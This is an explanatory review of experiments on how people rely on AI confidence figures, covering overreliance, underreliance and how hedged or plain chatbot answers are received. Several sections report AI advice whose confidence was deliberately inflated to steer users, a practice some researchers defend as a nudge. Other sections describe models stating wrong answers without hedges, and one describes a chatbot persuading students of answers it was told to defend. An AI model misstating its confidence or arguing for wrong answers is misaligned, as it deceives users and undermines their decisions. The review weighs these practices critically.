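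People can learn as fast from hesitant correct answers as from confident errors when the mismatch between confidence and accuracy continues. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers fitted a learning model to the choices of people who got feedback after every answer. The model's baseline level of trust moves after each outcome by a fraction of the surprise. That fraction was 0.46 after a wrong answer from an overconfident AI and 0.51 after a right answer from an underconfident one. The asymmetry between the effects of overconfidence and underconfidence may lie more in how people feel about a source than in what they learn from it.

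### A track record beside the confidence figure

Unlike the betting game, the experiment in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) told people the model's overall accuracy. The 1,224 crowd workers also saw its confidence in each prediction. They read profiles from real speed-dating events and predicted whether one person wanted to see the other again. In each of 40 rounds, they answered alone, saw the model's prediction, and answered again.

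The researchers varied three things independently:

- the model's confidence in its predictions (50% to 80%, or 80% to 100%)
- its stated accuracy on earlier data (60% or 90%)
- its observed accuracy on the first 20 predictions (55% or 95%), which participants learned only as a total after finishing them

For the other 20 predictions, the effects of raising each of these were as follows, in standard deviations:

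| | Higher confidence | Higher stated accuracy | Higher observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that a prediction was right | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Switching to the model's answer | No clear effect | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Trust reported at the end | No clear effect | 0.10 (may be chance) | 0.77 |

People who saw higher confidence said the predictions were more likely to be right, but didn't switch to those predictions more often. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as an estimate. They also suspect that participants were partly repeating the confidence score when they rated their belief, since they had just read a number between 0 and 1 and then had to give one.

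Confidence had little effect on switching even in the first 20 predictions, before any feedback (at most 0.15 standard deviations, which could be chance), so the results do not show that feedback made people ignore the confidence figures. In Li and colleagues' first city experiment, by contrast, people switched far more often when the AI's average confidence was higher.

One difference is that the speed-dating participants saw the model's stated accuracy beside every prediction. Another possible explanation, based on the cutoff model, is that participants realised they were hardly better than guessing, having been right only 54% of the time on the first 20 predictions. Many of the "low" confidence figures would then already have been above their cutoff, so showing higher figures would have made little difference.

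### When feedback leads people to reject right answers

In the last 20 predictions of Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, every group saw the same answers from the model, and 80% of them were right. People working without the model were right 63% of the time. Yet participants who had just seen the model score 55% on the previous 20 cases switched to its answers much less than those who had seen it score 95%. Their conclusion was reasonable, but the model's accuracy on those cases was a poor guide to its accuracy on the next 20. Similarly, Sah and colleagues' participants were reluctant to follow an adviser who had been wrong five times but was now always right.

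Feedback turns overreliance into underreliance in this way when the errors people have seen aren't typical of the answers still to come. After a burst of errors or an unlucky sample, for example, people continue to rely on the AI too little and make worse decisions as a result. The lower reliance is justified if the AI keeps making the same kind of error.

It also matters whether people can correct for the AI's misplaced confidence instead of discounting its answers altogether. Li and Steyvers asked 200 participants to judge, 50 times each, whether an AI had correctly picked the most common colour among moving dots. The colours were equally common, so the AI's confidence was the only clue. The AI was right half the time, and participants received feedback each time.

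| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 | Correct judgements, last 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People using the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end, when they also accepted 92% of its right answers. The feedback therefore reduced overreliance without causing underreliance. People could adjust by requiring higher stated confidence before accepting an answer, because the AI overstated its confidence consistently and was still more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones. When the AI was instead more confident in its wrong answers, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

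Those conditions were unusually good for learning, and people may correct too little outside them. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (2026) found that people did scale down the confidence of advisers who were generally too confident, but by much less than they should have, and still relied on them too much. People also gave too little weight to changes in an adviser's confidence from one question to the next, even though these changes were highly informative.

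A chatbot that argues for its answers may still persuade people who know it has repeatedly been wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 123 students discuss five reasoning questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to defend, and students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the model persuaded 95% of the students it had steered correctly all four times before, and 61% of those it had steered wrongly all four times. Students had felt especially unsure about the fifth question, which probably made them easier to persuade.

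Across four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that people distinguished helpful chatbots from unhelpful ones only when they got feedback. With feedback, they sided with a helpful chatbot 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%. Reliance also tended to start high and fall when errors came to light, rather than start low and grow with success. If that is typical, feedback mainly reduces trust, and an AI that loses trust over a few unrepresentative errors may need many right answers to regain it.

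## Experiments in which exaggerated confidence improved decisions

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) exaggerated an AI's confidence to offset *under-response*, the tendency to change one's answer less than the advice warrants. People's final answers became more accurate. In Li and colleagues' first city experiment, by contrast, people gained less from an AI whose confidence was ten points too high.

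The researchers first collected data on how 246 people take advice. Each person answered 32 questions of one of four types: which of two art periods a painting was from, which of two US cities a photograph was from, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, or what someone's income level was. Participants answered by placing a pointer on a sliding scale that ran from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other. They then saw the AI's advice marked on the same scale and could move their pointer. They earned money for confidence in right answers and lost money for confidence in wrong ones, but never learned which answers were right.

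The "AI" was really the average answer of earlier participants who had worked without advice. It was usually right, and people made too little use of it:

| Task | People before advice | People after advice | Advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 64% | 76% | 90% |
| Cities | 71% | 77% | 88% |
| Sarcasm | 73% | 76% | 78% |
| Income | 70% | 74% | 78% |

Anyone who had simply copied the advice would have beaten the average participant on every task.

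### Finding the best exaggeration

Vodrahalli and colleagues used these data to build a two-stage model of advice-taking. The first stage predicts whether a person moves the pointer at all, which people did about half the time. The second predicts how far they move it. Each stage is a small neural network with 12 inputs, including the person's age, education and confidence, the AI's confidence, and whether the two agree. The model predicted new participants' behaviour fairly well. The first stage had an AUROC above 0.81, and the second explained 73% of the variation in how far people moved the pointer.

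The researchers then looked for the change to the AI's confidence that would give the best final answers. They considered changes of this form:

$$g(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{sign}(A)\,(\alpha |A| + \beta)}}$$

Here $A$ is the original advice in log-odds, positive for one answer and negative for the other, and $g(A)$ is the probability that the user sees. The formula is easier to read in terms of the odds that the recommended answer is right:

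$$\text{displayed odds} = e^{\beta} \times (\text{original odds})^{\alpha}$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets a minimum, so that even a recommendation barely better than a coin flip looks fairly confident. With $\beta = 1$, no recommendation appears with less than 73% confidence. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how steeply displayed confidence rises with the original. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, nothing changes. Two invented settings show the difference:

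| Original confidence | Displayed if α = 1, β = 1 | Displayed if α = 2, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 77% | 60% |
| 70% | 86% | 84% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% |

Neither parameter can be negative, so the AI always recommends the same answer as before.

The researchers chose the parameters by running the altered advice through their model and minimising the log loss of people's predicted final answers. Log loss is a penalty that grows steeply when someone is confident and wrong. The best setting had a large $\beta$, which strongly inflates even weak recommendations. The researchers used the same setting for every user.

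In simulations, exaggerating the confidence of the advice raised final accuracy by 0.7 percentage points when the advice was right 75% of the time, by 1.9 points at 79% and by 3.1 points at 85%. Exaggeration pushes people towards wrong advice as well as right advice, so it helps more when less of the advice is wrong.

### Testing it on people

Vodrahalli and colleagues then recruited about 50 new US participants for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the inflated confidence. Participants who saw the inflated confidence were more accurate on nearly all the tasks, by roughly 2 to 6 points according to *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI. The gains were larger on the art and cities tasks, where the advice was most accurate.

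The researchers repeated the art and city tasks with 50 UK participants each, using the setting they had fitted to US data. With inflated confidence, final accuracy was 8.5 points higher on the art task and 1.7 points higher on the city task. With only about 25 people in each group, a difference of 1.7 points could easily be due to chance. In the combined US and UK data, the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.009). A much smaller p-value in the paper, 0.000004, is for the benefit of getting any advice at all.

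People also became more confident in the correct answer, and the evidence for this is far stronger (p < 0.000000001). But this measure adds a person's confidence when they are right and subtracts it when they are wrong, so anyone who is right more often than wrong can raise their score by being surer of everything, including their mistakes. Accuracy is therefore the better test of whether the exaggerated confidence helped.

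In another test on the art task, Vodrahalli and colleagues showed some people the same confidence level with every piece of advice, either 75% or 97.5%, so the number couldn't help them tell which recommendations to trust.

| Displayed confidence | People | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Inflated by the formula | 28 | 69.9% | 82.7% |
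| Always 75% | 23 | 63.2% | 79.8% |
| Always 97.5% | 24 | 70.3% | 81.5% |

The groups were small and started from different levels, so their exact order means little. But people shown a constant confidence figure improved at least as much as people shown the original confidence. Listening to the advice seems to have mattered more on this task than knowing when to doubt it.

### Why exaggeration helped here

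The most important reason is that the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. If a person and the AI make mistakes independently, the AI is right in 84% of their disagreements about paintings and 74% of those about cities. Switching to the AI's answer in a random disagreement about a painting is therefore about five times as likely to correct a mistake as to introduce one. For sarcasm and income, the AI is right in only 57% and 60% of disagreements. In Li and colleagues' city experiments, where the AI was right 70% of the time and people 65%, the AI is right in just 56% of the disagreements in which one of them is right, so a general push towards its answers could help much less.

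People also failed to use a lot of good advice. Stanford HAI reports that they revised their answers far more often when the AI's confidence was 80% to 90% than when it was 60% to 70%. They resemble the stubborn user in the 100-question example, who ignores advice given with a well-calibrated confidence of 85%.

Vodrahalli and colleagues calculate how much confidence an AI should state to an idealised user. Suppose the user is 60% sure of their answer, and is right that often, but follows the AI only if it states at least 70%. An AI that is 65% sure should state 70%, because the user then takes the better answer. An AI that is only 61% sure should state 61%. If it stated 70%, the user would take a slightly better answer but be 70% sure of something with a 61% chance of being right, and the log loss from that overconfidence would outweigh the gain. For a user who trusts the AI too much, the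 same reasoning can favour *understating* its confidence.

Without feedback, participants also couldn't discover that the confidence figures were too high, so the experiment didn't measure how much trust people lose in an AI once they see its confident errors.

Some of the "exaggeration" may also have made the figures more accurate. The original advice had an expected calibration error of 0.074, and averages of many people's answers tend to be cautious. On average, the advice leaned towards the right answer by a similar amount on all four tasks, although it was right on 90% of the paintings and only 78% of the sarcasm questions. Calibrated advice would have leaned further on the paintings, so the advice there was probably underconfident. If so, exaggeration helped most on a task where the original figures were too low.

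The researchers note that they didn't test experts and mostly didn't test advice that was less accurate than its users. They treated people's behaviour as fixed, although users may adapt to an AI over time. The method also needs an accurate model of how people respond, and nobody can model an individual perfectly. They write that the method isn't currently suitable for practical use, and concede that in their experiments "the AI can mislead the user".

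### People under-respond to honest figures too

The best way to present an AI's confidence seems to change if the figures have to be true. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky studied this with a fact-checking task in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026). In their first experiment, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw a calibrated probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o, could search the web, and learned the correct answer after every statement.

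People were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as the AI alone (73.3%). But they did better than the AI when it was unsure and worse when it was confident. The researchers describe this with a function, $V(x)$, which is the share of statements people judge correctly when the AI honestly tells them that the probability of "true" is $x$. Some values from the experiment:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | People who see it, V(x) | AI alone |
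|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

People would have done better to copy the AI's answer whenever its probability was below 33% or above 69%. They responded too little to the AI's probabilities, even though they got feedback and the probabilities were calibrated.

$V$ is also *convex*, meaning that its graph curves upwards like a bowl, so people do better with separate figures for different cases than with one average figure for all of them. Suppose the AI gives 42 statements a 24% chance of being true and 58 statements an 81% chance. People who see those figures judge about 76 of the 100 statements correctly. If they see the average of 57% for every statement, which is also calibrated, they judge only 64 correctly. So as long as people make the decisions and the figures must be calibrated, the best policy is to show people all the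 information the AI has.

$V$ was convex even though it accounts for people putting in less effort when an AI sounds sure. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its confidence was 50%. If that had hurt accuracy enough, $V$ would not have been convex, and hiding some of the AI's confidence would have been better.

A second experiment, with 2,000 people, compared five policies:

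| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide without the AI's assessments | 68.9% |
| People decide and see one of three figures (24%, 57% or 81%) | 72.5% |
| People decide and see the AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest alone | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% |

Three rough confidence levels worked as well as exact probabilities. Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about worked better than either, because people could no longer overrule it when it was probably right. Once the AI decided those cases, showing people its assessment of the rest hardly improved decisions.

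As AI improves, people lose more accuracy by under-responding to it. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, would judge 86.4% of these statements correctly by itself with web access. People who saw its probabilities would judge only 83.0% correctly if they responded to them as they did to GPT-4o's.

### Do people distrust the AI or overrate themselves?

People could under-respond to the AI's figures because they give them too little weight or because they give their own judgement too much. To separate these explanations, Agarwal and colleagues used answers from people who saw no AI assessment to estimate how much participants knew by themselves. They then compared the way participants combined that knowledge with the AI's probability to the way an ideal reasoner would.

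Participants' main error was overrating their own judgement. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. In a simple version of the model, where the ideal weight on each source is about 1, they gave their own information a weight of 1.6 and the AI's a weight of 0.8. The researchers estimate that correcting the weight on participants' own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight on the AI's would raise it by only 0.1.

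*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju that also fits this account. Among its 249 participants, those who overestimated their own competence tended to rely on the AI too little. The explanation may differ for experts, because earlier work by Agarwal and others found that professional radiologists gave too little weight to the AI even though they did not overrate themselves.

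Under-response is also weaker in some settings. In a question-answering contest described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams missed only 3.9% of their opportunities to get help from an AI, and it misled them on 1.7% of the questions they had first answered correctly. Exaggerating the AI's confidence could therefore have improved their decisions only slightly.

If the problem is that people overrate themselves, a developer could adjust their self-confidence and leave the AI's confidence figures unchanged. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) estimates that this could reduce both underreliance and overreliance, but the estimate assumes perfect control over people's confidence, which the paper calls unrealistic. The training that Ma and colleagues tested produced a clear reduction only in underreliance.

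### What happens when people see through the exaggeration

None of the five policies in the fact-checking experiment used false confidence. The three-figure policy was vague, but each figure was the true average for its group of statements. In an appendix, Agarwal and colleagues calculate what exaggeration would have done, but they did not test it on people.

In one thought experiment, a designer assumes that people will always respond to the AI's stated probabilities as they did when those probabilities were honest. The designer's best plan is then to have the AI state 100% whenever the true probability is 75% or more, and 0% whenever it is 32% or less.

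| Policy when people make every decision | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Honest figures | 73.5% |
| Exaggerated figures, if people never adjust | 74.7% |
| Exaggerated figures, once people learn what they mean | 73.3% |

Exaggerated confidence gains 1.2 points while people take the figures at face value, but it does slightly worse than honest confidence once they learn what the figures mean. Vodrahalli and colleagues asked 32 questions and gave no feedback, so their experiment could only measure the effect before people learn.

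The small loss at the end occurs because this plan shows statements with a 75% chance of being true and statements with a 99% chance as 100%, so even a user who knows about the exaggeration can't tell them apart. The formula that Vodrahalli and colleagues used keeps different confidence levels distinct. A user who had fully learned to convert its figures back to the original confidence would lose nothing, but would probably go back to under-responding. In either case the benefit depends on users not recognizing the exaggeration, and how long they take to recognize it is unknown.

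### The dispute over deliberate exaggeration

Vodrahalli and colleagues defend exaggeration as a possible *nudge*, a change in presentation that steers people without taking away any options. They argue that people are poor at intuitive probability and may not grasp what a confidence of 0.7 implies, and that a higher figure could help them do so. Zou also told Stanford HAI that inflated confidence may be closer to how people understand confidence, since someone often has to sound quite sure before others take their opinion seriously. On this view, an honest 70% is uninformative if everyone ignores it, because the belief the user ends up with is what matters.

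An obvious objection is that the figure is false. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces part of the constitution in which Anthropic asks its Claude models not to convey more or less confidence than they have. The constitution defines deception as trying to create false beliefs that people haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. Secretly inflated confidence creates a false belief about how often the AI is right, but it is less clear whether users would consent to it. Someone who knew that they tended to ignore good advice might accept a boosted figure, much as some people set their watch five minutes fast, but a developer would have to ask users to find out.

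Exaggeration may also count as manipulation. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes AI manipulation as misrepresenting information, or exploiting people's cognitive biases, in ways likely to undermine their decision-making. Inflated confidence misrepresents information, but its defenders can reply that it offsets a bias instead of exploiting one and improves decisions on average. Exaggerating for that reason is paternalistic, and *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) discusses when, if ever, it is right to influence people's choices for their own good.

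Even if exaggerating confidence is sometimes right, the developer has to know what is good for the particular user. The formula gives everyone the same boost, including users who already trust the AI too much and people who happen to know more than it does. Zou answers the worry about leading people astray by saying that some errors are inevitable because a fallible person makes the final decision, and that even a well-calibrated AI can't prevent them if people ignore it. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands a system without errors, but it doesn't help the person who gave up the right answer because of a confidence figure that the developer knew was too high.

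Users may trust a system less if they find out that it exaggerates its confidence. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) studied well-meant deception by displays on vehicles. Participants who learned in advance that a display might deceive them trusted it less, whether or not it did. A developer who admits to exaggerating may therefore lose some of the influence the exaggeration was meant to provide, but keeping it secret risks a larger loss if users find out later. They might also come to distrust honest figures from the same system.

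Inflated confidence may even make under-response worse by raising people's self-confidence, an effect found in *As Confidence Aligns*. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports that understated confidence can have the opposite effect. In its experiment, 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can indicate cancer. They practised with an AI that was right about 94% of the time, then worked without it. People who had seen the AI's original, underconfident probabilities became better calibrated, and their expected calibration error fell by 0.046. People who had seen calibrated and much more certain probabilities neither improved nor got worse. An AI display that improves people's decisions while they use it may therefore not be the one that teaches them to judge better without it.

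The same paper rejects secret misreporting but would allow altered figures if the alteration is explicit and serves a stated purpose, and if the true probability stays available. These conditions would answer much of the honesty objection. It is unknown whether exaggeration would still improve decisions if people were told about it, because Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't tell their participants.

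Some alternatives don't require a false figure. One is human-alignment, which keeps the AI's figures calibrated. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez developed it partly to explain why uncalibrated confidence had helped people in Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiment. A developer could also tell people how often they and the AI are each right (64% and 90% on the art task). If the aim is for the AI's answer to be the final decision when it is confident, the developer could openly let it decide those cases, which was the most accurate policy in the fact-checking experiment. That isn't an option where the law requires or the public wants a person to decide, but exaggerating the AI's confidence until people nearly always agree with it would also defeat the purpose of having a person decide.

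## Confident wrong answers from chatbots

In most of the experiments so far, each answer came with a percentage or a label. Chatbots usually provide neither, so people have to judge from the text how much to trust an answer.

Suppose a chatbot says the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville, when it is actually Port Vila. The chatbot might give the answer without saying how sure it is ("It's Luganville"), say it is certain ("I'm sure it's Luganville"), or add a fluent paragraph about the town's harbour and ministries. Each of these could mislead someone, but researchers have to vary them separately to find out how much each one does.

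### How many errors come without a hedge

Most wrong answers from recent models come with no warning. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five models with downloadable weights: Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. At the end of May 2026, they asked each model 142 factual questions on topics from trivia and geography to clinical medicine and popular misconceptions. Each question appeared once in full and once with a key detail removed. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

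The researchers didn't ask the models how sure they were. Two raters instead looked for hedges that the models had produced unprompted, and 75.3% of the wrong answers had none. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers | 72 | 128 | 64.0% |
| Answers without a hedge | 579 | 390 | 40.2% |
| All answers | 651 | 518 | 44.3% |

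Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, but the models hedged so rarely that this hardly helps users. Someone who looked up every hedged answer and accepted the rest would catch only a quarter of the errors, and 40% of the answers they accepted would still be wrong, compared with 44% if they accepted everything. The models' wording distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.56).

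Only 2.1% of wrong answers contained an assertive phrase such as "definitely". Another 73.2% were either plain statements or had a mild qualifier such as "likely" or "generally". Sadi and colleagues counted these two types together, so the share of wrong answers with no marker at all is somewhat below 73%.

Hedges are also hard to tell apart from qualifiers. The two raters at first agreed only moderately about the models' wording (a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They reached perfect agreement after rereading the definitions and scoring the answers again.

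The incomplete questions don't explain the lack of hedges. When a detail was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. They hedged their wrong guesses about as often as their wrong answers to complete questions (27% and 22%).

The error rates are a poor guide to everyday use because many of the questions were deliberately tricky, and 14 of them referred to a list of options that the models couldn't see. The researchers also told the models to be concise, which may have discouraged hedging, and they didn't test any proprietary models. The share of errors without a hedge varied by model, from 61% for Gemma 4 to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super.

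A much smaller check from July 2026 covers proprietary chatbots. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 six questions about visual details in films. The chatbots were often right, but all three failed to identify the vehicle that Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, a blue Toyota Aygo. ChatGPT answered that she drives a scooter, Gemini that she has no car of her own, and Claude that she drives a Toyota Auris, citing a database of film cars. None of them hedged, and the citation made Claude's answer look as if someone had checked it. Six questions are too few to establish a rate, but these errors show that the problem isn't confined to open models.

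### A plain answer passes for a confident one

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested nine models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on multiple-choice questions. Unless the prompt encouraged it, only about 5% of answers included any expression of confidence or doubt. When the researchers asked for one, more answers expressed certainty than doubt, and 47% of the certain answers were wrong.

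To find out how people read such markers, the researchers had 25 people play a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin. The questions were about national capitals that few participants would know. Participants saw only the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's…", and never the answer. They then chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later.

| Opening words | How often people relied on Marvin |
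|---|---|
| No marker ("The answer is…") | 86% |
| Marked as certain ("I'm certain it's…") | 89% |
| Hedged ("I'm not sure, maybe it's…") | 10% |

Marking a plain answer as certain raised reliance by only 3 percentage points, whereas hedging it lowered reliance by 77 points. The confidence heuristic may explain why people trust an answer marked as certain, but they rely on a plain answer nearly as much. If people respond to chatbots this way, the few wrong answers containing "definitely" matter much less than the many that express neither certainty nor doubt.

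Phrases in between had intermediate effects. People relied on answers that began with "I think it's" 44% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% and "I'm fairly certain it's" 64%. The figures for single phrases are very rough, because one person's choice shifts them by 4 percentage points. For example, people relied on answers that began with "I am not confident, maybe it's" 0% of the time, but 20% of the time when "I am" was shortened to "I'm".

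The high reliance on plain answers is partly due to the study's design. Participants could judge answers only by their opening words, while real users can often tell when an answer looks odd. Every participant also saw plain and hedged openings mixed together, which may have made the plain answers sound surer than they would from a chatbot that rarely hedges.

Zhou and colleagues then let three new groups of 25 people play 50 rounds with full answers and feedback. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored nothing. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong. For one group, Marvin was always certain when right and hedged when wrong. The other two groups met five exceptions during the first 20 rounds:

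| Exceptions in the first 20 rounds | Right decisions, first 20 rounds | Right decisions, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five wrong answers marked as certain | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers with a hedge | 66% | 98% |

The group that met no exceptions made the right decision 97% of the time overall. Hesitant correct answers did more damage at first than confidently wrong ones, but people recovered from them completely. They did not fully recover from confidently wrong answers, even though Marvin's wording perfectly indicated whether an answer was right in the last 30 rounds.

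This resembles the result of Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game, in which the AI's accuracy also differed between groups. Marvin was wrong half the time in every version, so a difference in overall accuracy is less likely to explain this result. The groups were small, though, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude people who weren't trying. Some of the people removed may have been those the wording misled most, so the true harm may have been larger.

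### The same test in other languages

How people react to expressions of certainty or doubt depends on how speakers of their language normally use them. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied model answers in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They tested how much people relied on the answers in every language except Mandarin, because the models rarely hedged in Mandarin.

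The researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each language besides English. Each person saw 30 geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, again with only the opening words of the AI's reply. Most of the openings came from real model output. Five were hedged, 15 were moderately sure, five were certain, and five were plain ones that the researchers added. Separately, they measured how often GPT-4o was wrong when it marked an answer as certain.

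| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on an answer marked as certain | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o was wrong when it marked an answer as certain | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Expected share of such answers that are wrong and accepted | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

In every language, people relied more on certain answers than on hedged ones. They tended to rely on plain answers even more than on certain ones, though slightly less in French and German than in English. The English figure for certain answers, 66%, is well below the 89% that Zhou and colleagues found with different participants and phrases, so the order of the three kinds of wording is better evidence than any single percentage.

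Japanese was the exception. The same people relied more on marked answers in Japanese than in English, whether the answers were hedged or certain. Japanese speakers routinely soften statements with phrases that translate as "I think", so a hedge is probably a weaker warning in Japanese. Models also hedge often in Japanese, and 59% of GPT-4o's marked answers in the language were hedged. A developer who counted hedges would conclude that Japanese users get more warnings, but those users are also more likely to disregard them.

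Each person answered in both languages, so the result can't come from Japanese speakers being more trusting in general. But with only five hedged phrases per language, one or two unusual ones could have influenced it. The last row of the table covers only answers marked as certain, so it doesn't show that Japanese users encounter more such errors overall. GPT-4o hedged most of its answers to them.

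### Longer explanations are more convincing

Chatbots often explain their answers, and an explanation can affect people's confidence even when it contains no words expressing certainty or doubt. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence. For multiple-choice questions, internal confidence was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For trivia questions, it was the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked whether its answer was true.

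In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's ordinary explanation of its answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right. They never saw the internal figure. Lower expected calibration error (ECE) and higher AUROC are better in the table. The "matched wording" rows come from a second experiment.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE of the model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
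| ECE of people's estimates, ordinary explanation | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE of people's estimates, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUROC of the model's internal confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUROC of people's estimates, ordinary explanation | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUROC of people's estimates, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. People who read the models' explanations could barely tell which answers were right, and on the multiple-choice questions they mostly erred by trusting the models too much. So the probabilities contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations didn't convey to readers.

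In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations that the researchers had varied in confidence and length. Each explanation began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", or a close variant. It was long (typically 64 to 115 words), short (24 to 34 words) or a single sentence of about nine words giving only the answer and the confidence phrase.

More certain wording and longer explanations both made people more confident in the answer. But the long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare sentence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that people read superficially and treated length as a sign of quality. The longer texts also contained more reasons, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of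 the extra reasons.

#### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The researchers also estimated the effect of having a model write "I am not sure" when its internal confidence was low and "I am sure" when it was high. This would have closed between a third and two thirds of the gap in AUROC between people and the model. It would also have closed about 70% of the gap in calibration error for GPT-3.5, half for PaLM 2, and all of the small gap for GPT-4o mini.

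This was a simulation. Participants saw sure and unsure wording regardless of the model's internal confidence, and the researchers then kept only the cases where the wording happened to match that confidence. No participant used a model whose wording was consistently informative, so they could not learn to rely on the wording.

The researchers also chose the boundaries between low, medium and high confidence that worked best on the same data, which inflates the result. For GPT-3.5, the average AUROC across all the boundaries they tried was 0.65 instead of 0.69, still better than the 0.59 for ordinary explanations.

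A further experiment with 81 people used no deliberately shortened explanations and gave similar results, so brevity doesn't explain the improvement. To produce the unsure versions in the main experiment, the researchers asked the model to explain *why* it wasn't sure. Readers therefore often got reasons for doubt along with the hedge, which may explain part of the improvement.

Matched wording improved participants' estimates but did not make their own answers more accurate, because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answer after reading the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

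Li and Steyvers's formula implies that a warning helps someone who is close to guessing only if they can turn to another source. Marvin's players could look answers up, and they made almost no mistakes when the wording of the answers matched their correctness.

### Why chatbots write this way

Chatbots give confident wrong answers partly because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which one they will prefer. Training then pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

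Zhou and colleagues gave an open-source reward model questions about capitals, each followed by the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those expressing certainty scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86. Training with this reward model would therefore discourage hedging without encouraging expressions of certainty.

The human comparisons behind the reward model show a similar but much weaker pattern. Hedges appeared in 5.0% of the answers that people rejected and 4.5% of those they preferred. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% against 2.72%). People therefore mildly preferred answers with no marker of either kind, rather than answers in confident language. Most of the errors in Sadi and colleagues' 2026 data also had no marker.

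Those comparisons don't prove that people dislike hedges themselves. People may have rejected the hedged answers because those answers were vague or wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' own test of nine models, answers with a hedge were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers marked as certain.

The stronger evidence comes from comparing models before and after RLHF. Versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 without it hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and versions with it did the reverse. These are old models, and developers have since changed their training methods, so the size of the effect today is unknown.

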